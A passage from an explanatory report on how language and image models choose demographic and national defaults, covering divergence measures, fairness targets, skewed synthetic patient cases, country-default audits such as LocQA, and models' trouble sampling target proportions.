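JSD(*q*, *P*) = ½ Σ *q*(*a*) log₂[*q*(*a*)/*M*(*a*)] + ½ Σ *P*(*a*) log₂[*P*(*a*)/*M*(*a*)]

The sums run over the categories *a*, and a category with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common.

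If a model writes only women and the target is half women and half men, the average *M* is 75% women and 25% men. The first sum is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415. The second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208. Averaging the two sums gives a divergence of 0.31. Against a workforce that is 33% women, the same outputs score 0.46. A model that writes 77% women scores only 0.06 against the even target, so the measure rises slowly as outputs begin to move away from the target.

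### What AP-Bench found

Each model's overall score averages its divergence for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. It uses only the prompts that asked for these traits, because characters rarely mentioned them otherwise. The scores ranged from 0.508 for Gemini to 0.606 for Qwen. Chance can't explain scores this high, because samples of this size would almost never have produced a score above about 0.033 if the models had followed the target exactly.

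Sexual orientation contributed most, with scores from 0.776 to 0.933, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest. A divergence score can't exceed the share of characters that would have to change category to reach the target, so at least 93% of Claude's characters would have had to change. Between 94% and 98% of adults in the six populations with suitable data are heterosexual, so at most about 7% of Claude's characters were heterosexual.

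Grice's maxims suggest one possible explanation. Writers seldom mention that a character is heterosexual, since readers assume it, so when a text does mention a character's orientation, the character is often gay or bisexual. A model told to mention orientation may therefore write a gay or bisexual character. Zheng, He and colleagues also caution that these prompts don't measure what models write spontaneously. In a separate experiment, women made up 79% of Gemini's characters when the prompt didn't mention demographic traits, 48% when it asked for gender alone and 67% when it asked for all four traits.

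To test how much the choice of comparator matters, the researchers kept every output and replaced the resident shares with equal shares for each category. The overall scores fell by only 0.04 to 0.07, but the scores for individual combinations of trait, place, job and format rose or fell by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. If an evaluator had passed every combination that scored below a limit of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the swap would have changed between 12.8% and 40.0% of the verdicts.

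The models' characters matched neither standard closely. When the researchers blended the two standards, all six models scored best against a mixture that was 60% to 70% equal shares, which nobody had proposed as a target.

The assessment also changed when Zheng, He and colleagues compared the gender of characters in American stories with the workforce for each job. A model that makes all its nurses women is close to the nursing workforce but far from the resident population. If it makes all its engineers women, it is far from the resident population and even farther from the workforce. Over the six jobs, every model was slightly closer to the resident population than to the workforce, by 0.030 to 0.061.

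The measurements have some weaknesses. Another language model labelled the traits in the texts, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 432. Suitable statistics on race or ethnicity existed for only five of the twelve places. These problems could shift the scores, but the scores stayed between 0.42 and 0.63 in simulations with labelling errors of up to 20%.

### From distance to unfairness

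A large divergence shows only that a model's mix is far from a target. Zheng, He and colleagues say that an evaluator needs two more premises to conclude that the mix is unfair. The first is that unfairness is the distance between the model's long-run mix and the target that would remain after everyone had considered all the arguments. The second is that the measured score is close enough to that distance.

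The second premise is harder to defend. It requires that 30 outputs represent what the model would produce in the long run, that census residents represent the public the writing depicts, and that the arguments examined so far represent all the arguments anyone could make. Collecting more outputs helps only with the first requirement. Zheng, He and colleagues leave open whether their target is the only justified one, so their scores measure distance from a target backed by stated reasons.

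Even a perfect score on proportions would not measure how the model portrays people. For example, a model could make half its chief executives women and write all of those women as cold and friendless.

### Simulations and historical scenes

For some uses, matching the real proportions within a job seems clearly right. Suppose a company is building software to detect unequal pay and wants 5,000 invented employees to test it on. Those employees should have the proportions of a real workforce, including its pay gap. In the comparison by van der Linden and colleagues, men in the real data earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the occupations with suitable data. In the profiles from three of the four models, the median gap was zero. A tester who used those profiles could conclude that the software had failed, or that it worked and there was no gap to find.

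Historical scenes need the proportions of their own time and place. Most workers in the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, in the 1840s were young women, so the city's overall population, then or now, would give the wrong mix. Getting this wrong can be offensive as well as inaccurate, as when Google's Gemini drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers in 2024.

Zheng, He and colleagues can accept both cases, because each has a purpose that justifies the figures. In practice, though, users often don't mention their purpose. "Write thirty American chief executives" could come from a novelist, a teacher or someone testing payroll software, and the same thirty characters won't suit all of them. So the model has to infer the purpose before it can choose a population. A request for "test data" or "a case report" is a fairly good clue.

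### Patients invented for medical students

Teaching cases for doctors are perhaps the best argument for matching. Students learn which patients tend to have which diseases partly from examples, so a misleading mix could affect their later diagnoses. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 short patient descriptions for each of 18 diagnoses and compared the patients' demographics with published American figures. Some of the diagnoses, such as bacterial pneumonia, affect all groups similarly, while others have known differences between groups, such as sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

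GPT-4 exaggerated the differences in disease rates between demographic groups. Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) reports that 97% of the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described were Black and 81% were Black women. For 12 of the 18 conditions, the share of at least one racial group differed from the real share by more than 20 percentage points.

The next generation of models did no better. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, and collected 36,000 patient descriptions. The racial error exceeded 20 points in 14 of 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 of 18 for DeepSeek-R1. The typical excess of Black patients was 44 points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-4 isn't exact, because Docking and colleagues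 used its published results instead of rerunning it. But their prompts specified American patients, which should have made it easier to match American figures.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning helps explain the result. In a sample of 20 cases, it often based a patient's race on a disease being "more prevalent in" some group, without citing figures. This is a poor way to choose a patient even when the disease is more prevalent in that group. Suppose a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 13% of the population as in everyone else. The group's share of patients is (3 × 0.13) / (3 × 0.13 + 0.87), or about 31%. A model that always picks the higher-risk group will place every patient in it, although more than two thirds of real patients are outside it.

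A student who has seen only Black patients with sarcoidosis may be slow to recognise it in anyone else. Matching each group's share of residents would also be wrong here. The group in the example would make up 13% of patients instead of 31%, and students would learn nothing about the difference in risk.

Other studies found similar errors for sex and race. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, 90% of the heart failure patients GPT-4 generated were men, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4 over-represented men in 93% of the heart and circulatory conditions tested, and GPT-4o, a later model, did so in 73%. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven models by having them generate health records for 20 diseases, and found errors in the racial proportions of all seven. For HIV,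 hypertension and pre-eclampsia, most of the models over-represented Black patients by more than 10 percentage points.

The problem extends beyond American models and American categories. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared patients generated by three Chinese models with national figures for China. The models' patients were too often male, Han, highly educated and well paid, and too often lacked health insurance. One model made 79.2% of its hypertension patients male, compared with 42.4% in the national data.

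These results are strong evidence that older models fail to match disease rates, although newer ones may do better. They don't establish that national rates are always the right target for teaching. Medical schools in Atlanta and rural Maine prepare students for different patients, and both might prefer local figures. National rates are a sensible default for a course on how common diseases are, but a course on avoiding missed diagnoses might deliberately include more patients from groups in which doctors tend to miss a disease.

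### The case for equal visibility

Small groups rarely appear when a model matches real-world proportions. If it gives equal weight to each resident of England and Wales, a list of thirty characters will include a Jewish one only about 13% of the time. Someone who wants children to meet people of different faiths in a storybook has a good reason to show each faith more often than that. Equal shares for each category would do so, but the result would depend on how someone drew the categories.

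A minimum share would be less drastic. For example, each of the eight categories could get at least 3% of the characters, with the rest divided by population. Zheng, He and colleagues point out that such a rule has to specify which groups it covers, how high the minimum is and how to divide what remains. Choosing 3% over 2% or 5% is hard to justify.

### The case for correction

Others want fiction to improve on reality. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research that people who don't see others like themselves in a profession are less likely to consider it attainable, and that role models who defy a stereotype can increase motivation and confidence. On this view, copying a workforce that is 33% women helps keep it that way. Van der Linden and colleagues treat the workforce figures as a description, not a standard of fairness, and suggest that showing more women in high-status jobs could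 be seen as aspirational.

Zheng, He and colleagues express one kind of corrective target as a formula, in which each group's population share *P*(*a*) has a weight *ω*(*a*):

*P*corr(*a*) = *ω*(*a*)*P*(*a*) / Σ *ω*(*b*)*P*(*b*)

If a group makes up 10% of the population, giving its members three times the weight of everyone else raises their share of the characters to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. The aim of correcting an injustice doesn't determine how large the weight should be. Someone has to decide which groups need correction, by how much, on what evidence, and whose share will fall. Being a numerical minority isn't enough to justify a higher weight, because a small group may be privileged and a large one excluded.

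A developer who adopts such a target has to choose a social ideal. Matching real-world proportions is meant to avoid that choice but does so only in part, because deciding whether to match residents or job-holders also depends on what someone thinks the characters ought to do.

Correction also makes a model's outputs harder to interpret. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, the target is 30%, and 30% of a model's characters belong to the group. The model may have followed the policy, or it may write too many characters from that group for some unrelated reason. Zheng, He and colleagues prefer to first measure how far outputs depart from population shares, and to argue separately about which departures are desirable.

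### The case for no target

Someone could also reject all these numbers. A novelist who asks for one chief executive wants a good character, and statistics about residents or workers don't make Margaret a better choice than Kenji. Someone who takes this view can still object if a model writes the same person every time, and can measure the repetition without setting target proportions.

One such measure is entropy, used earlier for the spread of simulated users' replies. For gender, it is 0 bits if all the characters are women and 1 bit if half are. Van der Linden and colleagues found an average of 0.66 bits in the real workforce, compared with 0.15 in Mistral's profiles, 0.30 in GPT-4's and 0.45 in Gemini's. Gender therefore varied less within an occupation in all three models' profiles than in the real workforce.

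Entropy is useful for detecting repetition, but it is a poor goal. A developer who maximises it gives every category an equal share, which is itself a target. Entropy also can't show which group is underrepresented. For example, a set of chief executives with 33% women and a set with 67% women both have an entropy of 0.91 bits.

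## Which populations models assume when the request names none

The case for letting a model infer the population depends on its guesses reflecting who its users are. If they reflect its training data instead, users in places that are written about less will keep getting answers meant for somewhere else. Researchers can find out which population a model assumes by sending it requests that name none and recording which population each reply fits.

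### Questions with 49 sets of answers

LocQA, which Google researchers describe in *Location Not Found*, covers more languages than the other tests. It has 44 questions, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "What is the shape of a stop sign?" Annotators translated them into 12 languages and found the correct answers for 49 locales, giving 2,156 question-answer pairs. Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and Japanese has one. The United States appears under both English and Spanish.

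The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They added no other text, so the language was the only clue to the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the answers in each response, and its judgements matched human ones in 92% of a sample of 80.

In the 11 languages other than English, about 50% of responses included the American answer. Some of these were correct anyway, since LocQA gives Indonesia the same drinking age as the United States, 21. To allow for this, the researchers define global bias as a difference:

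*B*US = *P*obs − *P*exp

*P*obs is the share of responses that include the American answer. *P*exp is the share of correct local answers that match the American one, counting each of a language's locales equally. The bias for a language is *P*obs minus *P*exp, and the researchers average it over the languages. The expected share was 26%, and the average bias was 0.24. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

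The subject of the question greatly affected how much models favored the American answer. For questions about the state and country, such as the emergency number, models gave the American answer in 41% of responses, compared with an expected 10%. For the three questions about law, they gave it in 59%, compared with an expected 54%.

### What the American answers were doing there

The researchers use "intrusion" for responses in which the model gives a correct local answer and adds the American one, which made up 17.5% of all responses. They use "selection" for responses in which the model prefers an answer that is right in the United States and in some of the language's other locales but wrong in the rest, which made up 8.7%. For example, telling a Spanish speaker to dial 911 is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain, where the number is 112.

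In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one, a pattern the researchers call erasure. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed might answer 17 September 1787, the date the American one was signed. Another 1.4% of responses explained the local answer by contrasting it with the United States, and most of the remaining American answers were coincidences.

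Unlike erasure, an intrusion may not mislead the user. One model, asked in Korean for "my international phone code", replied that it depends on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. The researchers count this as an intrusion, but it is also a conditional answer that a Korean speaker in Los Angeles would find useful. Without the intrusions, the American answer would appear in about a third of responses, and the excess over the expected share would fall from 24 percentage points to 6 or 7.

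Malaysia would be a more useful second country than the United States for most people who ask in Indonesian, because it borders Indonesia and its language is very close to Indonesian. The researchers find that models tend to add the United States whatever the language, which suggests that the habit comes from training rather than evidence about the user.

The formula also exaggerates the bias of models that list several answers. German, for example, has three locales. If none of them shares the American answer to one question and one shares it for another, the expected share across the two questions is (0 + 1/3) / 2, or about 17%. A model that correctly lists all three countries' answers to both questions will include the American answer once, even if it never mentions the United States, so its observed share is 50% and its bias is 0.33. The problem doesn't arise in Hebrew, Hindi, Italian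 or Japanese, which have one locale each.

Models that avoid a definite answer get lower bias scores. Gemini found neither a correct local answer nor the American one in 18.2% of responses, for example because the model had refused or hedged. A model that always replied "It depends on the country" would have a bias of about −0.26, although it would help no one. The models' ranking stayed much the same when the researchers excluded such responses, so evasive replies don't explain it. But a low score is still weak evidence that a model serves local users well.

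### Large countries and small ones

LocQA's other measure, regional bias, compares countries that share a language. For a country *c*, it is a ratio:

*B*R(*c*) = *P*obs(*c*) / *P*exp(*c*)

*P*obs(*c*) is the country's share of all matches between the model's answers and the correct answers for that language's countries. *P*exp(*c*) is the share it would have if every country's answers appeared equally often. Suppose Brazil and Portugal have different answers to ten questions, and a model gives Brazil's answer to nine of them and Portugal's to three, with both answers given to two. Brazil has 9 of the 12 matches, or 75%, against an expected 50%, so its score is 1.5. Portugal's is 0.5.

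The United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1 in Spanish, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below 1. France scored above 1 in French, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo scored below 1. The United States scored above 1 in English, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa scored below 1.

Countries with more speakers of the language generally scored higher, but the relationship was far from proportional. A country with ten times as many speakers as another typically scored only 0.19 higher. The logarithm of the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation between countries, compared with 14% for the number itself.

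This favours large countries if every country counts equally, but not if every speaker does. If one country has ten times as many speakers as another and they score 1.1 and 0.91, the larger one gets only about 1.2 times as many matches, so it is under-represented per speaker. The gap in scores would probably be wider if countries never shared an answer and models never listed several, since both push scores towards 1.

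### Before and after instruction tuning

A base model has learned only to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to respond to requests. The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They first showed both versions three simple questions with answers, such as "What is 2+2?", so that the base models would answer in the right format.

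In every model family, the instruction-tuned version had a higher global bias, while regional bias tended to fall. The researchers attribute both changes to tuned models listing more answers per response that were valid in some country, which spread the matches among a language's countries but also meant the models gave the American answer more often. Across models, the increase in answers correlated strongly with the increase in global bias (*r* = 0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was weaker (*r* = 0.47) and could be due to chance.

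This explanation is plausible, but the German example offers another reason for the strong correlation. Listing more answers raises the global score even when all of them are correct for the user's language. The comparison therefore shows that tuned models include American answers more often, but not that they mistake the user's country more often.

The researchers also repeated the questions with the country specified, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that answered more than 70% correctly, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their remaining errors (*r* = 0.64). A larger share can still mean fewer American answers. If one model gives 10 American answers among 100 errors and another gives 5 among 20, the second is better for Mexicans, although its American share is 25% rather than 10%.

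### Legal questions in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, looked at which country's institutions a response mainly describes, so an American answer that appears beside a local one does not automatically count. They wrote 60 prompts on subjects such as tax, labour rights and health care, removed anything that pointed to a country, and produced matching English and Chinese versions. They tested four models from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

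Each model received every prompt under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. One bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses without knowing which model had written them. A second annotator labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83.3%. The table shows the percentages for all seven models combined.

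| Instruction | Language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Be helpful | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| Be helpful | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| One answer only | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
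| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

In English, the models usually avoided choosing a country unless the instruction demanded a single answer, and then they mostly chose the United States (74.5%). Without that instruction, an ordinary user would get a purely American answer about a quarter of the time. In Chinese, the models chose China about half the time regardless of the instruction.

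The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's country. With the single-answer instruction, the Chinese developers' models assumed the United States for 81.1% of English prompts, compared with 69.6% for the American developers' models. All seven models were more likely to assume China when prompted in Chinese and the United States when prompted in English, although to different degrees. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 assumed the United States for 25% of English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%.

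When asked in Chinese, the models almost never replaced the Chinese framework with the American one, which is consistent with LocQA's low rate of erasure. The models respond to the evidence in the request, but they treat language as stronger evidence of the country than it is. A Chinese student in Toronto who asks in Chinese about income tax may get an accurate account of China's system instead of Canada's. Wang and Suresh recommend that models not choose a country by language alone, but ask for the location or state which country the answer covers.

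The prompts were short phrases such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and real questions usually contain more clues. Wang and Suresh also don't claim to have isolated the effect of language, because translation can slightly change a prompt's meaning and companies may add hidden instructions to their models.

*LUCid* (2026), another audit, similarly found that every model tested assumed a Western setting in most of its responses when a question depended on location and the model had no information about the user.

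### When the app supplies a location

LocQA and the jurisdiction audit do not give the model the user's location, but app developers often add it to the model's instructions, as Col and Chan (2026) note in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*. A model told that the user is in Toronto does not need to infer the country from their language, so the audits may overstate how often users of such apps get the wrong country's rules.

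But models also use a supplied location when it is irrelevant to the request. Col and Chan gave five models 100 open-ended prompts, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and paired each prompt with the name of each of 193 countries. For a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B began, "Time is a tide in Kiribati". When a short user profile named a country, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned that country in 22.3% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.0% and GPT-5-nano in 9.3%. Without a supplied location, each model mentioned it in at most 0.04% of responses.

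Claude mentioned the country less often when the location was in the developer's instructions (3.8% of responses) than when it was in a profile above the user's message. The developer's instructions in the experiment also included "avoid being generic", which may have made some models more likely to mention the country.

A profile could affect the output even when it contained no information. When Col and Chan replaced the country with "Unknown", the share of Llama's responses with a geographic reference rose from 0.04% to between 0.5% and 2.9%, and some models wrote phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". A developer who adds a location to improve answers about the drinking age may therefore also change the stories people in different countries get.

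### Pictures of "a person"

When a model invents people, its default shows in the mix of people it produces. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two image generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, with four descriptions that most people would consider interchangeable. Each model generated 400 photorealistic pictures for each description, 3,200 in total. The table shows the percentage of faces that software classified as women.

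| Description | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A human being | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| A person | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| An individual | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| Someone | 99.5 | 72.5 |
| All four | 93.7 | 29.4 |

When asked for "a human being", Google's model draws mostly women and OpenAI's draws mostly men. Users don't mean different things by the phrase depending on which model they use, so something other than users' intentions must be shaping the output of at least one model. The world's population is about half women, so it doesn't explain either result. Pooling the models' pictures would hide the problem, because women make up 61.5% of the total, which looks like a mild imbalance.

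GPT's results also changed with the wording. The share of women was 0.8% for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone", although neither phrase specifies a gender. Someone auditing the model with only one of these phrases could have concluded that it draws nearly all men or mostly women, depending on the phrase.

The models agreed on other traits. The software classified about 96% of the faces from each model as white, and the average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. The racial figures are not fully reliable, because the software classified none of Gemini's faces as Black, although about 6% of Gemini's pictures of "an individual" had skin in the two darkest of six categories. Balestri also warns that make-up and lighting can change the measured skin tone, and that the software recognises only two genders.

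Models that write text differ in a similar way. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 invented more women than men, while two Llama models invented more men than women. About 29% of the people GPT-4o invented were non-binary.

A model may also describe the local pattern correctly when asked but not reproduce it. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared models' answers about which gender people associate with a role with the media content the models generated. The answers agreed fairly well with surveys in four countries (average correlation 0.81), but in the generated content, six of eight models shifted significantly towards men. The male share for cooks was 16% in the answers and 79% in the content. The researchers note that film and television also over-represent men, so the models may be copying the media in their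 training data.

### Whose sense of politeness

Some judgements depend on a population without appearing to. For example, "Is this message rude?" can have different answers for a teenager and a retired teacher. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate texts for offensiveness and politeness on five-point scales, then compared the ratings with those of people whose age, race, gender and education were recorded.

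Both models' ratings were closer to White annotators' ratings than to Black annotators', by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. For offensiveness, the distance between the models' ratings and an annotator's also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of the annotator's age, which would add up to 0.4 points over 40 years. The models' ratings were not significantly closer to either men's or women's ratings.

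These effects were small, and demographic traits explained little of the variation in how far the models were from each annotator. Schäfer and colleagues concluded that neither model had one clear default persona. The models they tested are now outdated, but the study shows that a default can be a slight lean towards several groups, which is harder to notice than a default such as giving an American emergency number.

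### Whether an American default fits the users

A defender of current models can reply that these audits use the wrong standard. LocQA gives New Zealand the same weight as the United States, although far more users probably mean the United States. Suppose 60% of people who ask its English questions mean the United States, and the seven English-speaking locales all have different answers. A model that gave the American answer 60% of the time would match the share of users who mean the United States, but its regional score would be 0.6 / (1/7), or 4.2, which is a severe bias by LocQA's standard.

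This is a good objection to LocQA's results in English, but it does little to explain the American answers in other languages. Few people who ask about the emergency number in Indonesian or Hindi mean the American one. Spanish is an exception, because the United States has tens of millions of Spanish speakers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so their Chinese-language users are probably more likely than Chinese speakers in general to live in Taiwan, Singapore or Canada.

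To test the objection, researchers would need to know, for each service and language, what share of users mean each country when they ask a given kind of question. Published figures cover only part of this. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) introduced data by country on topics, ages and use per person, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, ranks countries by messages per person. None of these pages shows which languages people use in each country.

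India is particularly important to the English figures. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* reports that India had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. Yet LocQA's English-speaking locales don't include India, because the researchers looked for countries with at least a million native speakers. Anthropic has put the American share of Claude use at 21.6% and, in November 2025, put India's at 5.8%, again without breaking down either figure by language.

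The closest thing to the missing table comes from older logs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) published about a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. About 21.6% of users' IP addresses were in the United States, and 53% of the exchanges were in English. If Americans wrote only in English and were as active as everyone else, they would account for 21.6 / 53, or about 41%, of the English exchanges. The United Kingdom and Canada would add another 11%, and almost half would come from the rest of the world.

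On these figures, the United States is a sensible first guess for a question in English, but it would be wrong for most users if they all meant the country they were in. With the penalties used earlier for nurses' pay (2 for a question or a correction and 10 for an unnoticed wrong answer), a guess that is right 41% of the time has an expected penalty of 5.9 if the model doesn't state it, compared with 2 for asking. Stating the guess would be better than asking only if at least 83% of the users who got a wrong answer noticed the error.

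The 41% is a rough estimate for today's services. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that later additions to the logs contain many automated requests with identical wording, and excluded conversations from September 2024 onwards. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) warns that the logs may over-represent certain kinds of user. The logs record the country and text of each conversation, so researchers could still replace the estimate with a count of English exchanges by country.

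Even an exact count would show only where users are, so the novelist in Oslo would be recorded as a Norwegian asking about Norway. A company could find out more by asking a small random sample of users which country they had meant. Corrections that users volunteer would be a poor substitute because they come only from people who noticed the answer was wrong.

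## Whether a model can produce the proportions it is meant to match

A developer may know which population its users mean, have good statistics for it and decide to match its proportions. It still has to get a model to write characters in those proportions, even though the model answers each user without seeing its other replies.

### One character at a time

Suppose 60% of the people in some job are women, and 1,000 users each ask for one character who does it. A model that always picks the more likely gender will write 1,000 women instead of about 600.

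A language model doesn't have to behave like this, because it draws each word at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature determines how strongly it favours the likelier options. If the model gives option *i* the probability *pᵢ*, then at temperature *T* it chooses that option with probability

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

If the model's probabilities are 0.6 for a woman and 0.4 for a man, it writes a woman 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5, 88% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.1. With the right probabilities and a temperature of 1, it would write roughly 600 women and 400 men across 1,000 conversations, even with no information in any conversation about the others.

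In practice, a model's probabilities are often lopsided. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 separate times to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the likelier one every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to the other option, so its choice did depend on the stated percentages. It also stated the 70/30 split correctly when asked to describe the distribution.

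Raising the temperature would not have helped much. On some targets, GPT-4o gave its most likely answer over a million times the probability of the runner-up. Restoring a 70/30 split would then take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

Jang and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes models worse at matching target proportions. They measured the share of outputs that would have to change for the proportions to match the target. For Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 20% before instruction tuning and 54% after. For OLMo-2, it rose at every stage of training after the first, from 24% to 44%.

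When a user asks for ten characters in a single reply, the model can choose each one based on those it has already written. If the target is 60% women, it can write four men after six women. It could match the target more reliably than random sampling, because ten random draws from a 60/40 split produce exactly six women only 25% of the time.

A developer could give separate conversations some of this advantage by telling the model which characters it has already written. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose digits fairly evenly when the prompt listed all its earlier choices, but not when it listed only the last one. For invented characters, the developer would have to label and count every character the model writes for any user.

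### Fifteen distributions and 11 models

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) is the largest comparison of the two conditions. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 15 probability distributions, ranging from a yes-or-no outcome and the bell curve to distributions of interest mainly to statisticians. In the batch condition, a model produced 1,000 values in one reply. In the independent condition, it produced one value in each of 1,000 separate calls. A model passed if a statistical test didn't reject its values at the 1% level.

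When generating values in batches, the median model passed on one of 15 distributions, and the best, GPT-4o, passed on six. With separate calls, Llama 4 Scout passed on one and the other ten models passed on none. Batches became less accurate as they got longer, especially beyond 1,000 values.

The test is strict enough that, with 1,000 draws from an even split, a model fails if it is off by slightly more than 4 percentage points. An error that small hardly matters for fictional characters, but many errors were much larger. For an outcome that should have occurred 70% of the time, six of the 11 models had an error of 0.31 or 0.32 with separate calls. A model that always chose the likelier outcome would have an error of about 0.30, so these six probably did almost exactly that. GPT-4o's error on the same task was close to zero when it made the draws in a batch.

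Zhao and colleagues also tested the kind of proportions a developer might want for invented people. Six models each wrote 1,000 image-generator prompts describing a person in a coat, with a separate call for each prompt. The instructions gave US census shares for gender and for race or ethnicity. The table shows the percentage of people in each group.

| Group | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | GPT-OSS |
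|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.5 | 25.0 | 39.6 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 97.2 | 78.7 |
| White | 57.5 | 41.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 70.5 | 51.3 | 45.0 |
| Hispanic | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 27.1 | 6.5 | 42.9 | 10.3 |
| Black | 12.6 | 24.7 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 15.6 |
| Asian | 6.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 29.1 |
| Other | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o wrote no Hispanic people, although the instructions asked for one in five. The coats were supposed to be evenly divided among seven colours, but Llama 3.3 made 96% of them green. The instructions included a sample answer about a Hispanic woman, which may have influenced some models.

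Asking for one trait at a time didn't generally help. When gender was the only trait, DeepSeek wrote 48% women, but the other four models in that test wrote between 97% and 100%. They may have been choosing the more likely option, even though the share of women was only one percentage point higher than the share of men. They may also tend to write a lot of women, as the models that invented chief executives did.

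Some later models had the same problem. Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini models, 1,024 times each, to pick one of four computer servers to inspect, with an equal chance for each server. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each picked one of the servers only about 0.1% of the time instead of 25%.

### Drawing the trait outside the model

The simplest remedy is to have ordinary software make the random choice, so that the model only has to write the character. For a 60/40 split, a program generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.6, the program adds "make the character a woman" to the request. Otherwise, it adds "make the character a man". Over 1,000 requests, the share of women will usually be within 3 percentage points of 60%.

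The program can also give the model the random number and let it work out the choice. Gu and colleagues found that the most capable models can do this, though they can fail when the conversion is complicated. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model writes a random-looking string and applies a rule to it, so it doesn't need an outside number. For example, it could convert the string to a number, divide by 10 and write a woman if the remainder is from 0 to 5. This brought models close to the requested probabilities and worked best with highly capable ones.

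Many chatbots can now run code, so they could call a random number generator themselves. But a model asked for one chief executive has to recognise that a random draw would be useful, with no hint of this in the request.

Someone also has to list the options and their shares. This is feasible for gender or religion, but *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that for many requests nobody can list the valid outputs in advance. For example, there is no table of all the personalities a chief executive might have.

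A program that generates characters has to draw correlated traits together. Suppose 10% of a country's residents belong to an ethnic group, 5% follow a certain religion, and all the followers belong to the group. If the program draws the two traits separately, each trait's total will still look right, but only 0.5% of characters will have both traits instead of 5%. Another 4.5% will follow the religion without belonging to the group, a combination that doesn't exist in that country.

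### Asking for several options with probabilities

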